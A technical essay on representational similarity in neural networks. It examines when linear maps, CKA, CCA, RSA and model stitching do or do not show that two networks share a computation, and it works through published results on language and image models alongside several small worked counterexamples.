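The construction starts with a model in which all the label weights have the same length, $\rho$, and each activation makes its smallest angle with the weights of its correct label. It then creates a second model by shuffling the weights among the labels and moving the activations with them, so that each activation keeps its length and its angle to the correct label's weights. Both models rank the same label first on every input, but they rank the other labels differently.

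A version with four labels fits on a circle. In the first model, the weights for cat, dog, ship and truck point up, right, down and left. In the second, dog and ship are swapped. Each activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's weights. With $\rho = 3$, both models give a photograph of a cat a 91% probability of being a cat. The first model gives dog 4.5% and ship 0.2%, while the second gives ship 4.5% and dog 0.2%. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13. With $\rho = 12$, both models give cat a probability of 99.999%, and the divergence falls to 0.00007. But the activations are the same for both values of $\rho$, and with equal numbers of each label, the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's has an R² of only 0.5.

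The theorem's proof relied on differences between log-probabilities, and the two models' differences move further apart as $\rho$ grows. At $\rho = 12$, the log-probability of dog minus that of ship is +12 in one model and −12 in the other. This barely affects the KL divergence, because it weights each label by its probability and both labels are extremely improbable. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

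They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and restricted the last layer to two units so that they could plot it. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships. In a retrained copy, it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can have quite different last layers. However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.13, higher than at any point in the simulation, so this isn't an example of nearly equal outputs. Two units is also unusually few for ten labels.

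To recover a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities directly and gives improbable labels as much weight as probable ones. For each label, they divide its log-probability in each model by a measure of how much that log-probability varies relative to a reference label, then compute how much the difference between the models varies across inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and keep the largest value. (Two further terms receive almost no weight in the experiments.) If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 means that a linear map relates them and 1 is the maximum.

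The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for a two-unit layer but about 0.00012 for a layer with 4,096 units, a typical size for a language model with 8 billion parameters. The CIFAR-10 pair were about 1.55 apart. So the bound explains what kind of closeness matters, but not why large trained networks align as well as they do. In a small experiment on a synthetic task, networks with wider layers were closer in the new distance and had more similar representations, which suggests that capacity helps.

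### How well trained language models line up

A recent test, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), began with five models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others that each turn a text into a single vector. It trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors, then applied it to another model's vectors after converting them with a fitted linear map. For one pair of models, accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.5% to 93.1%. The largest drop among the listed pairs was from 97.0% to 91.2%, on a dataset of questions. These maps were fitted on text from the same dataset used to test them. With maps fitted on unrelated text, accuracy was 71% to 86% on news articles, against 92% to 93% for the target model's own vectors, and 54% to 80% on encyclopedia entries, against 99%.

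They then stitched together 34 pairs of text-generating models at the last layer, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some pairs wrote coherent answers. Human raters gave the output of the better pairs 3.0 out of 5, the worst pairs 1.1, and good single models 4.5. The results on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions were as follows.

| Activations from | Readout from | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
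|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

The combined score tracks the score of the model that supplies the activations. Qwen does as well with Llama's readout as with that of Gemma, a model that scores no better than guessing. This is because the readout at this point is a matrix, and a linear map followed by a matrix is another linear readout of the first model's activations. Qwen already has a linear readout that predicts the next token well. The experiment shows that one can build another from the second model's token weights, without using any of that model's earlier layers.

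The pattern of failures fits this interpretation. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text correlated at 0.898 with how often the two models split a passage into the same tokens. This is roughly what we would expect from Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because it applies to models that give the same probabilities to the same labels.

Gorbett and Jana also draw a modest conclusion, that the compatibility is not "evidence of shared reasoning". They base it partly on a test at different depths. Between Qwen and Llama, maps fitted a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through gave 0% accuracy, and only maps in the last one or two layers succeeded. But as they describe it, the test sends the mapped activation straight to the second model's final readout, skipping the remaining layers. Even that model's own middle activations might well produce nonsense if treated this way.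 They also report that every map fitted its training data to machine precision. With 1.55 million pairs of real activations, this can't refer to prediction error, and it presumably describes how accurately the software solved the equations. The test therefore doesn't show how well a linear map fits the middle layers.

Other comparisons find partial agreement. Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of about a billion parameters, built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Last-layer CKA was between 0.61 and 0.84 on translated sentences, and between 0.12 and 0.25 on mismatched ones. Different groups built the models, so design choices shared within one model family can't explain the result.

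*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a much smaller test with a French model trained on roughly 90 million tokens. A rotation fitted on 194 word pairs matched 69% of 48 new French words to the correct English word in GPT-2. The figure was 25% with an English model that had the French model's architecture and 71 times as much training text but had failed to learn grammar. The paper concludes that alignment depends on grammatical competence. One failed model and 48 words are weak evidence for that, but the result counts against the idea that architecture and plenty of text are enough for alignment.

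Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to sentences that are close together in activation space. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among each sentence's nearest neighbours (the closest 0.5% of the set). It was 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, and 0.48 for a varied sample. The models' representations match much more closely on broad differences, such as topic, than on fine ones. The grammatical set also scored lowest with Procrustes and linear regression.

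### Hard tasks and few solutions

None of this explains why the layers before the last should match. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending identifiability theorems to intermediate layers as an open problem. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers an answer for networks that meet certain conditions. It builds on an informal idea from Cao and Yamins (2024) that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it, and the more alike the solutions must be.

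They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map carries one exactly to the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from their order and scale. Their first theorem shows that weak alignment can imply strong alignment. Suppose a unit in one network computes $\max(0, z_1)$, and the corresponding unit in the second network computes $\max(0, z_1 + z_2)$ when a linear map is used to write it in the first network's coordinates. The first unit's output has a kink where $z_1 = 0$, and the second's has one where $z_1 + z_2 = 0$. An invertible linear map can't remove a kink or move it to different inputs. So if the next layers are also linearly related, the kinks must occur at the same inputs, and the units must match.

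This holds only for units that have a real nonlinear effect on the next layer. Let $d$ be the number of units in the layer, and let $m$ be the fewest such units with which any network of that design can solve the task. The theorem guarantees that at least $m/d$ of the units match. Harder tasks have a larger $m$. If a task needs 400 of 512 units, at least 78% must match.

The second theorem needs weak alignment only at the final layer being compared. If each earlier layer is minimal (roughly, if none of its units is redundant), strong alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". Combined with Roeder and colleagues' result, this theorem would overturn the pessimistic conclusion about last-layer maps, because equal outputs would imply a linear map at the last layer. That map would in turn imply matching units all the way back, so the networks would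 share a mechanism in nearly the strictest sense.

There is some evidence of this process in image networks. In earlier work, Thobani and colleagues found that copies of an AlexNet-like network with different random starts were close to linearly related just before the nonlinear step in each layer, and much less so just after it. The next matrix made them close to linearly related again. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the nonlinear step mixes in differences specific to each copy, and the next matrix discards them.

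How much the theory says about ordinary networks depends on the size of the errors. Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version, in which the fraction of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d_r}$$

where $e$ is the error of the linear map at the final layer, $d_r$ is the number of units in layer $r$, and $L_\ell$ limits how much the error can grow on each step back. Suppose the error can double at each of ten steps, the layer has 1,000 units, and $\theta$ is 0.9. To guarantee a match for even half the units, $e$ must be no more than about 0.002. Nielsen and colleagues showed that nearly equal outputs don't by themselves ensure a small error at the last layer, let alone one that small.

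The exact version also has exceptions. They form a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would almost never be among them, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi say it remains to be checked whether trained networks avoid the exceptions and whether those networks are minimal. The permutation transformers use six algorithms for one task, so they must violate at least one of the theory's conditions, though ordinary networks might meet the conditions more often.

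Transformers need separate treatment. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Researchers usually fit their maps between language models on this stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that linear alignment can spread backwards along it, but doesn't force its individual units to match. Researchers would have to look for matching parts inside the blocks, in the attention heads and in the hidden units between them.

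## Can a linear map exist when the computations differ?

A linear map can exist when the computations differ, as two small examples show. In the first, the networks have identical activations and differ only in their readouts. In the second, the activations differ in the small part that determines the output, but a linear map still fits almost perfectly.

### Identical activations, different readouts

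Take two networks that each receive two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both have a layer of three units with the activation

$$h = (x_1,\ x_2,\ x_1x_2)$$

The third unit is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which a ReLU can compute as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. One network outputs $x_1x_2$, the AND of the inputs, and the other outputs $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, their XOR.

| Inputs | Activation in both networks | AND network | XOR network |
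|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two networks' outputs agree on only one of the four inputs. But the identity matrix maps one network's activations onto the other's with an R² of 1, and CCA, CKA, RSA and Procrustes also give a perfect match. Stitching doesn't reveal the difference either, because the XOR readout produces XOR from either network's activations. Any similarity score that depends only on the activations must be the same for this pair as for two copies of the same network.

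Engineers often freeze a trained network and fit a new readout to it for another task. The original network and the new one then have the same internal activations but different outputs.

The AND and XOR networks in this example do share a computation, up to the layer being compared, but the map doesn't show that they do. One of the networks could instead compute its third unit as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which has the same value on all four inputs. The activations and every score would stay the same, even though the steps leading up to the activations were different.

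Comparing the networks' outputs would reveal the problem here, but not in general. Suppose both networks had a fourth unit that held the XOR. One network outputs that unit, while the other ignores it and computes the XOR from the first three. Now the activations and the outputs match on every input. But if we forced the fourth unit to 0, only the first network's output would change, so the two still don't use the same variables.

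### A small signal under a large one

The linear map is exact in the AND/XOR pair, but maps between separately trained networks rarely are. When a map is inexact, which information it misses matters a great deal.

Let $s$, $a$ and $b$ be three independent properties of an input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For photographs, $s$ might be whether the picture is light or dark. One network has the activation $(10s, a)$ and the other has $(10s, b)$. Each network outputs its second unit. In the second network the variance is 100 for the first unit and 1 for the second, 101 in total. A linear map from the first network predicts $10s$ perfectly and can't predict $b$ at all, so

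$$R^2 = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

The outputs are $a$ and $b$, which agree half the time. Two people tossing coins would do as well.

The other tests mostly give the same impression.

| Test | Score for the variance pair |
|---|---|
| Regression, R² | 0.990 |
| Procrustes with a scaling factor, R² | 0.980 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 0.99 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 |
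| CCA, average correlation | 0.5 |

CKA favors the large signal even more than regression does because it squares the variances again. The large signal holds just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA discards $a$ and $b$ before comparing anything and gives a perfect score. Only CCA gives the two directions equal weight, averaging a correlation of 1 with a correlation of 0. Equal weighting is a drawback when many directions contain only noise, and CCA did worst of the tests when Kornblith and colleagues tried to match corresponding layers.

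Averaging the correlation unit by unit, as Wu and colleagues do, would also give about 0.5 here. But that result depends on each signal having its own unit. If we rotate the second network's activations by 45 degrees, its units become $(10s + b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(10s - b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each is now almost entirely $s$, and the average correlation rises to 0.995. Trained networks usually spread their variables over many units, so the rotated version is more realistic.

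The readout can scale up the second unit as much as necessary, and its output then depends entirely on a signal that makes up 1% of the variance. R² measures how much of the activation variance a map recovers, regardless of how much the network relies on each part of it.

### Good fits that come from the data

The networks in the variance pair at least share $s$, a property that both compute from the input. A map can also fit well when the networks share only the inputs the researcher fed them.

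In the simplest case, the map fits by chance. Kornblith and colleagues' proof implies that a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs can match even random numbers. With more inputs, if the target activations are random noise, the expected R² on the fitted data is $d/(n-1)$ for $d$ units and $n$ inputs. For 512 units, that is 0.51 with 1,000 photographs and 0.05 with 10,000. On new photographs, the 1,000-photograph map would have an R² of about −1 if the activations were normally distributed, so testing the map on held-out inputs reveals a chance fit.

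Holding inputs back does nothing about input carry-over. Suppose the activations in two layers are both linear functions of the input, $h_A = W_A x$ and $h_B = W_B x$. If the first layer has lost none of the input, some matrix $M$ undoes $W_A$, and then

$$h_B = W_B M h_A$$

for every input, old or new. The linear map is perfect, and all it does is recover the input from one layer and feed it into the other. A layer of 64 units with random weights preserves 32 inputs in this way almost certainly, so the source network needn't have learned anything.

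Nonlinear layers make the input harder to recover with a linear map, but often only slightly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied small networks with 32 binary inputs. A linear probe on the second-to-last layer of an untrained network could recover one of those inputs with at least 98% accuracy. The risk that a linear map mainly reflects shared input is probably greater in transformers, because the residual stream begins as a vector for the current token and each block only adds to it. Two language models could align well in their early layers largely because both still encode the current token.

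### The solutions of a linear network

Input carry-over raises the question of how much information a network keeps that its output doesn't depend on. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers this completely for networks with two layers and no nonlinear step. The first matrix turns the input into a hidden activation, $h = W_1x$, and the second turns that into the output, $W_2h$. The whole network is therefore equivalent to the single matrix $W_2W_1$, but many pairs of matrices have the same product.

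Part of this freedom is that we can multiply $W_1$ by any invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse, and regression from one version to the other will still score 1. The rest comes from input that the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues split the input into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the data but don't matter, and directions in which the data never vary. A hidden layer can carry plenty of irrelevant input, and even mix it with the relevant part, as long as the readout cancels it.

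They then derive formulas for all pairs of matrices that minimize training error, and for three subsets of those pairs. In the table, $H$ stands for the hidden activations on all the training inputs.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1 \rVert^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
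| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert H \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | Fixed, up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$ | Fixed, up to rotation or reflection |

Braun and colleagues showed that hidden representations can be almost arbitrary, using a task in which a network learns the properties of 16 items arranged in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They found a network that solves the task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic. In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are, and these representations are task-specific. The minimum representation-norm solution to the hierarchy task places items closer together the nearer they are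 in the hierarchy.

A small example with three networks shows how this affects R². The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1.

| Network | Hidden activation | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 1 | $(x_1,\ 0)$ | First unit | $x_1$ |
| Full 1 | $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$ | First unit minus second | $x_1$ |
| Lean 2 | $(0,\ x_2)$ | Second unit | $x_2$ |

A linear map from Full 1 to Lean 2 has an R² of 1, although their outputs are unrelated, because Full 1 still carries the whole input. The map from Lean 2 back to Full 1 has an R² of 2/3. Lean 1 always gives the same output as Full 1, but the map from Lean 1 to Full 1 has an R² of only 1/3. Ranking Lean 1 and Lean 2 by how well they predict Full 1 would therefore put Lean 2 first, even though it computes something else.

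Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Their networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and took 100 random steps through a class of solutions, with training error held at its minimum. At each step, a ridge map predicted one network's hidden activations from another's. When the two networks computed different functions, R² was highest if the source was a least-squares solution, lower if it was a minimum representation-norm solution, and lowest if it was a minimum weight-norm solution. R² was slightly higher on average for pairs with the same function, but it depended more on the class of solution than on the function. Among pairs with the same function, R² was lowest when the map predicted a task-agnostic network from a task-specific one. RSA was no more reliable, since its correlations drifted unpredictably whenever a task-agnostic network was involved.

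The simulation used only 4 training inputs for 16 hidden units, so some of those high scores must be chance fits. On 4 inputs, a task-agnostic layer can have 4 independent directions, which is enough to reproduce any target apart from the effect of the ridge penalty. A task-specific layer has only 2, one for each output. Still, the ordering doesn't depend on the small sample, because the R² values for Lean 1, Full 1 and Lean 2 hold for any number of inputs and come from carry-over alone.

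In a shorter conference version, Braun and colleagues conclude that a high R² justifies ruling out different functions only if both networks are task-specific. This is slightly too generous, because task-specific networks can still compute different functions. For example, a network that outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and one that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ would both keep exactly the two inputs, so the map between them would be perfect. Among task-specific linear networks, a perfect map in both directions shows that the outputs are linear recodings of each other, which is much more than such a map usually shows, but it doesn't show that the networks compute the same function.

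The AND/XOR pair also depends on spare information, since the AND readout ignores the network's first two units. If each network kept only the value it outputs, R² would drop from 1 to 1/3. How worried we should be about such pairs therefore depends on whether anything pushes networks to discard information they don't use.

### Which pressures tie representation to task

Good performance on new data doesn't guarantee task-specific hidden layers. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have task-agnostic ones. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't guarantee them either. Input noise reaches the output through the product $W_2W_1$, so its effect depends only on the network's overall function, and it adds the same error to Lean 1 and Full 1.

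Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight is multiplied by the activation it acts on, so large activations make the output fragile, whether or not they are relevant. An error in the first layer is multiplied by the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert H \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + c\Big)$$

where $P$ is the number of training inputs and $c$ doesn't depend on the choice of solution. Apart from $c$, the bracket contains exactly what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so only they are optimal. If every weight in the miniature networks receives independent noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error rises by about $3\sigma^2$ in Lean 1 and $7\sigma^2$ in Full 1. Carrying $x_2$ around and then cancelling it is free until the weights become unreliable.

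Braun and colleagues suggest that training may favour robust weights, either implicitly or through explicit penalties on large weights, and that this may be why separately trained networks so often align. The formulas describe which solutions exist but don't determine which of them training finds.

Braun and colleagues show that nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although no comparable catalogue of their solutions exists. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. This did not change the predicted label for any training image.

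A stricter version of the experiment used only changes that preserve the output exactly: rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones. All three made the networks more fragile to noise in the weights, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. These experiments measured similarity tables and fragility, not R² between networks, but nuisance units would also affect R². Two unrelated networks given the same set of large nuisance units would become a variance pair.

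### Easy features take up most of the variance

Experiments by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann suggest that ordinary training produces something like the variance pair, at least in small networks.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to report two features of its 32 binary inputs through separate output units. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was the parity of four other inputs (whether an odd number of them were 1). The network computed both perfectly on inputs it hadn't seen. From the second-to-last layer onwards, the two features also serve the same function, since each determines one output. They then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in that layer each feature could predict.

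*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed the experiment, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Someone who looked only at that plot would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

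If a second network matched this layer in every respect except the hard feature, a linear map could reach an R² of about 0.95 while missing half of what the network does. The network uses the 5% of variance that the map would miss. In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the layer's predicted activations with the hard feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the layer. This flipped the network's outputs for the hard feature without affecting those for the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the outputs for the hard feature also took a much smaller change than flipping those for the easy one.

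The imbalance has several causes. The network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has mastered it, especially while the hard feature is improving. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a parity in several ways, which spreads the parity's variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. How often a feature occurs also matters, since features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, even though the network was perfectly accurate on both.

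The direction of the bias varies. In networks trained to convergence with dropout (switching off random units during training) and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature had slightly more variance. Convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes gave most variance to colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets gave most to shape, which they were slowest to learn. In transformers, features that came earlier in the required output tended to get more variance than later ones. So we can't correct for the bias by assuming that small signals represent difficult features. Still, the size of a signal depended heavily on factors other than its role in the output.

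The 2025 paper shows how this affects RSA comparisons between networks, using five networks for each combination of tasks. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look especially similar even to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs. A researcher who used similarity to guess which networks perform the same task would often have been wrong.

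Lampinen and colleagues note that the networks trained on both features resemble those trained only on the easy feature because they share part of their computation. The high score accurately reflects that shared part, but it is misleading as a measure of the whole computation. They also raise the possibility that the widespread alignment between separately trained systems consists mainly of the easiest features, which dominate every representation whether or not they matter most. A more optimistic possibility they suggest is that all learning systems face the same constraints and so arrive at similar solutions. Wu and Khosla's language models agreed on broad differences between sentences far more than on fine ones, which is at least compatible with the first possibility.

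### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that similar representations guarantee similar function, and they support the proof with a large experiment. At first glance, their result rules out the AND/XOR pair.

Almudévar and Ortega's framework measures the information that a restricted set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, can extract from a layer's activations. The usable information that the activations provide about a quantity is the lowest loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without them, minus the lowest loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with them. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if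 neither adds usable information about the input itself. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega measure representational similarity by R² in both directions and keep the lower value.

By the theorem, if a map in $\mathcal{V}$ carries each representation to the other without loss, the two are functionally similar for every task that is a function of the input. The theorem requires $\mathcal{V}$ to be closed under composition, as linear maps are. It holds because if $\psi$ maps A's activations exactly onto B's, then applying $\psi$ and then B's readout to A's activations gives the same result as applying B's readout to B's activations. So A's activations are at least as good as B's for B's task, and the same argument works in reverse.

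The two networks in the AND/XOR pair have identical activations. With all four inputs equally likely, a linear reader can extract all the information about the AND (0.81 bits) and the XOR (1 bit) from either network. The networks are therefore functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense for every task, and the theorem is correct.

Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity requires agreement between the predictions of ideal readouts, which extract all the available information, but not between those of the networks' actual readouts. The proof likewise uses B's readout on both sides and never uses A's. The theorem is therefore about what someone could decode from a layer, whereas the AND/XOR networks differ in what they do decode. A lossless linear map in both directions establishes that the same information is linearly available, which is one possible meaning of a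 shared computation, and the theorem states what follows from that.

The variance pair also falls outside the guarantee, but because its map isn't lossless. One network's activations carry a full bit of information about $b$ and the other's carry none, so the two are not functionally similar even by this definition. The R² of 0.99 doesn't reflect this difference. Replacing the 10 in the activations with 1,000 raises R² to 0.999999, yet the second network's activations still carry no information about $b$. The guarantee requires an R² of exactly 1, and no lower threshold guarantees anything similar.

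Almudévar and Ortega trained or collected 58 image models and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted functional similarity as high when the stitched model's accuracy was more than 95% of the receiving model's own. As R² approached 1, the proportion of pairs that met this threshold approached 100%. (Many pairs with a low R² also met it, so a good fit isn't necessary.) These results are only limited evidence that the gap between an R² of 0.99 and 1 is harmless in practice, because the models in each comparison were trained on the same dataset, and therefore on the same labels. Signals that matter for those labels are likely to be present in both members of a pair, so the experiment was unlikely to include a pair like $(10s, a)$ and $(10s, b)$, whose members have learned to output different things. The models were also all supervised image classifiers, and none were transformers.

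One part of the study involved networks with identical activations but different outputs. To test whether similarity on a detailed task carries over to a coarser one, Almudévar and Ortega froze models that sort pictures into 100 classes and trained new readouts to sort them into 20 broader ones. Each original model and its new version are a milder case of the AND/XOR pair, since they share every layer below the readout but give different answers. That difference doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a probe built for one model will work on another, and the theorem provides the assurance they need. However, it doesn't show whether the second model uses the information the probe detects.

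## Can a shared computation be hidden from a linear map?

Two networks can give the same output on every input, using the same information, and still have no good linear map between them. Almost any network can be one half of such a pair. Split it at some layer into a first part $f$, which turns the input into an activation, and a readout $g$. Then choose an invertible nonlinear transform $T$, apply it after $f$, and apply its inverse before $g$. The new network's output is

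$$g\big(T^{-1}(T(f(x)))\big) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks give the same output for every $x$. At the split, however, the original network has the activation $f(x)$ and the new one has $T(f(x))$. If $T is nonlinear enough, no matrix maps one to the other, even approximately.

Like the two XNOR circuits, these networks produce the same outputs and have the same information available, but in general they share variables only if nonlinear alignment maps are allowed.

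If we add $T$ and its inverse as extra layers, $f(x)$ still appears inside the new network, once before $T$ and once after the inverse. A researcher who compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other would find it. But a trained network could compute $T(f(x))$ from the input without producing $f(x)$ on the way, and its readout could use $T(f(x))$ directly, in which case no layer would match.

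### The shear pair

Suppose network A has the activation $(u, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables across inputs, and outputs the sign of $v$. Network B has the activation $(u, w)$, where $w = v + ku^2$, and outputs the sign of $w - ku^2$. Since $w - ku^2 = v$, the outputs always agree. On a plot, the map $T$ from A's activation to B's moves each point up by $ku^2$, so horizontal lines become parabolas.

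To find how well a linear map can recover $v$ from B's activation, we need a few variances. The variance of $u^2$ is 2, so the variance of $w$ is $1 + 2k^2$. The covariance of $v$ and $w$ is 1, because $v$ enters $w$ with a weight of 1 and is independent of $u$. B's other unit doesn't help, since $u$ is uncorrelated with $v$ and also with $w$ (the average of $u^3$ is 0). The best prediction therefore uses $w$ alone, plus a constant, and

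$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(v, w)^2}{\text{Var}(v)\,\text{Var}(w)} = \frac{1}{1 + 2k^2}$$

This is 0.33 for $k = 1$ and 0.05 for $k = 3$. A quadratic map recovers $v$ exactly, by subtracting $ku^2$ from $w$.

Scores for the whole layer are higher in some tests, because both networks store $u$ in the same way.

| Test | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression from B to $v$ alone, R² | 0.33 | 0.05 |
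| Regression from B to A, R² | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Regression from A to B, R² | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes with a scaling factor, R² | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| CCA, average correlation | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Linear CKA | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Stitching B into A's readout, agreement with A | 73% | 57% |

The stitching row uses the least-squares map, and random guessing would score 50%. Regression from B to A can't fall below 0.5 however large $k$ is, because $u$, which has no effect on the output, makes up half of A's variance. Here an irrelevant signal contaminates the relevant one and lowers the score of networks with identical outputs, whereas in the variance pair a large irrelevant signal produced a high score for networks with unrelated outputs.

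### A recoding that leaves nothing for a linear map

With binary variables, the linear fit can drop to exactly 0. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be independent bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and recode the pair as $(b_1, b_1b_2)$. XNOR is multiplication in this notation, so the recoding is the same one that translated one XNOR circuit into the other. Multiplying the two new numbers gives back $b_2$, because $b_1 \cdot b_1b_2 = b_2$.

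A linear map can't do that multiplication. The correlation between $b_2$ and $b_1$ is 0 because they are independent. The correlation between $b_2$ and $b_1b_2$ is the average of $b_2 \cdot b_1b_2$, which equals $b_1$ and so also averages 0. No linear combination of the two numbers helps to predict $b_2$, so R² is 0 even though the recoded activation determines $b_2$ completely.

This result depends on the test inputs. If $b_1$ is +1 with probability $p$, the correlation between $b_2$ and $b_1b_2$ becomes $2p - 1$, so

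$$R^2 = (2p - 1)^2$$

For $p = 0.9$ that is 0.64, and the fit is perfect if $b_1$ is +1 on every test input. A researcher could get any result from 0 to 1 for the same two networks by changing the mix of inputs.

The Othello model in Lee and colleagues' survey seems to be an example from a trained network, since linear probes could read a piece's owner from it far better than its colour. A piece's colour is the product of two bits, one for whose turn it is and one for whether the piece belongs to that player, so a code that is linear for ownership is nonlinear for colour. If a second network stored colour instead of ownership, a linear map between the two would do badly on positions from whole games but could do very well on positions where Black is always to move. The colour probes still did better than chance, so the trained network matches the idealised example only roughly.

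### What hiding costs

A's readout in the shear pair needs only the sign of one unit. B's readout must first compute $ku^2$ and subtract it. ReLU units can only approximate a square with straight segments, and it takes eight of them to stay within 0.06 of $u^2$ for values of $u$ between −3 and 3. The binary recoding is cheaper to undo, since

$$b_1 \cdot c = \max(0,\ b_1 + c) + \max(0,\ -b_1 - c) - 1$$

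where $c$ is the recoded bit. That takes two ReLU units, but also an additional layer, because no single weighted sum followed by a threshold can do it. The first part of the network has to do extra work as well, to produce the recoded activation. And since B recovers $v$ as the difference between two numbers that may be much larger, noise in its weights would do more damage than in A.

A nonlinear recoding cannot hide a shared computation at the last layer of a standard classifier or language model, because the readout there is a single matrix followed by the conversion to probabilities. This is why Roeder and colleagues could prove that, given enough labels, two networks with equal outputs have last-layer representations related by a linear map. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, since later nonlinear layers can undo a recoding.

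Other recodings cost nothing because the network can absorb them into its existing weights. Between two linear layers, any invertible matrix is free in this sense. Around a ReLU there are fewer options. One can reorder the units, as long as the weights on both sides follow the new order. One can also multiply a unit by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, because

$$\max(0, cz) = c\,\max(0, z)$$

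This fails for negative $c$. With $c = -1$ and $z = 1$, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

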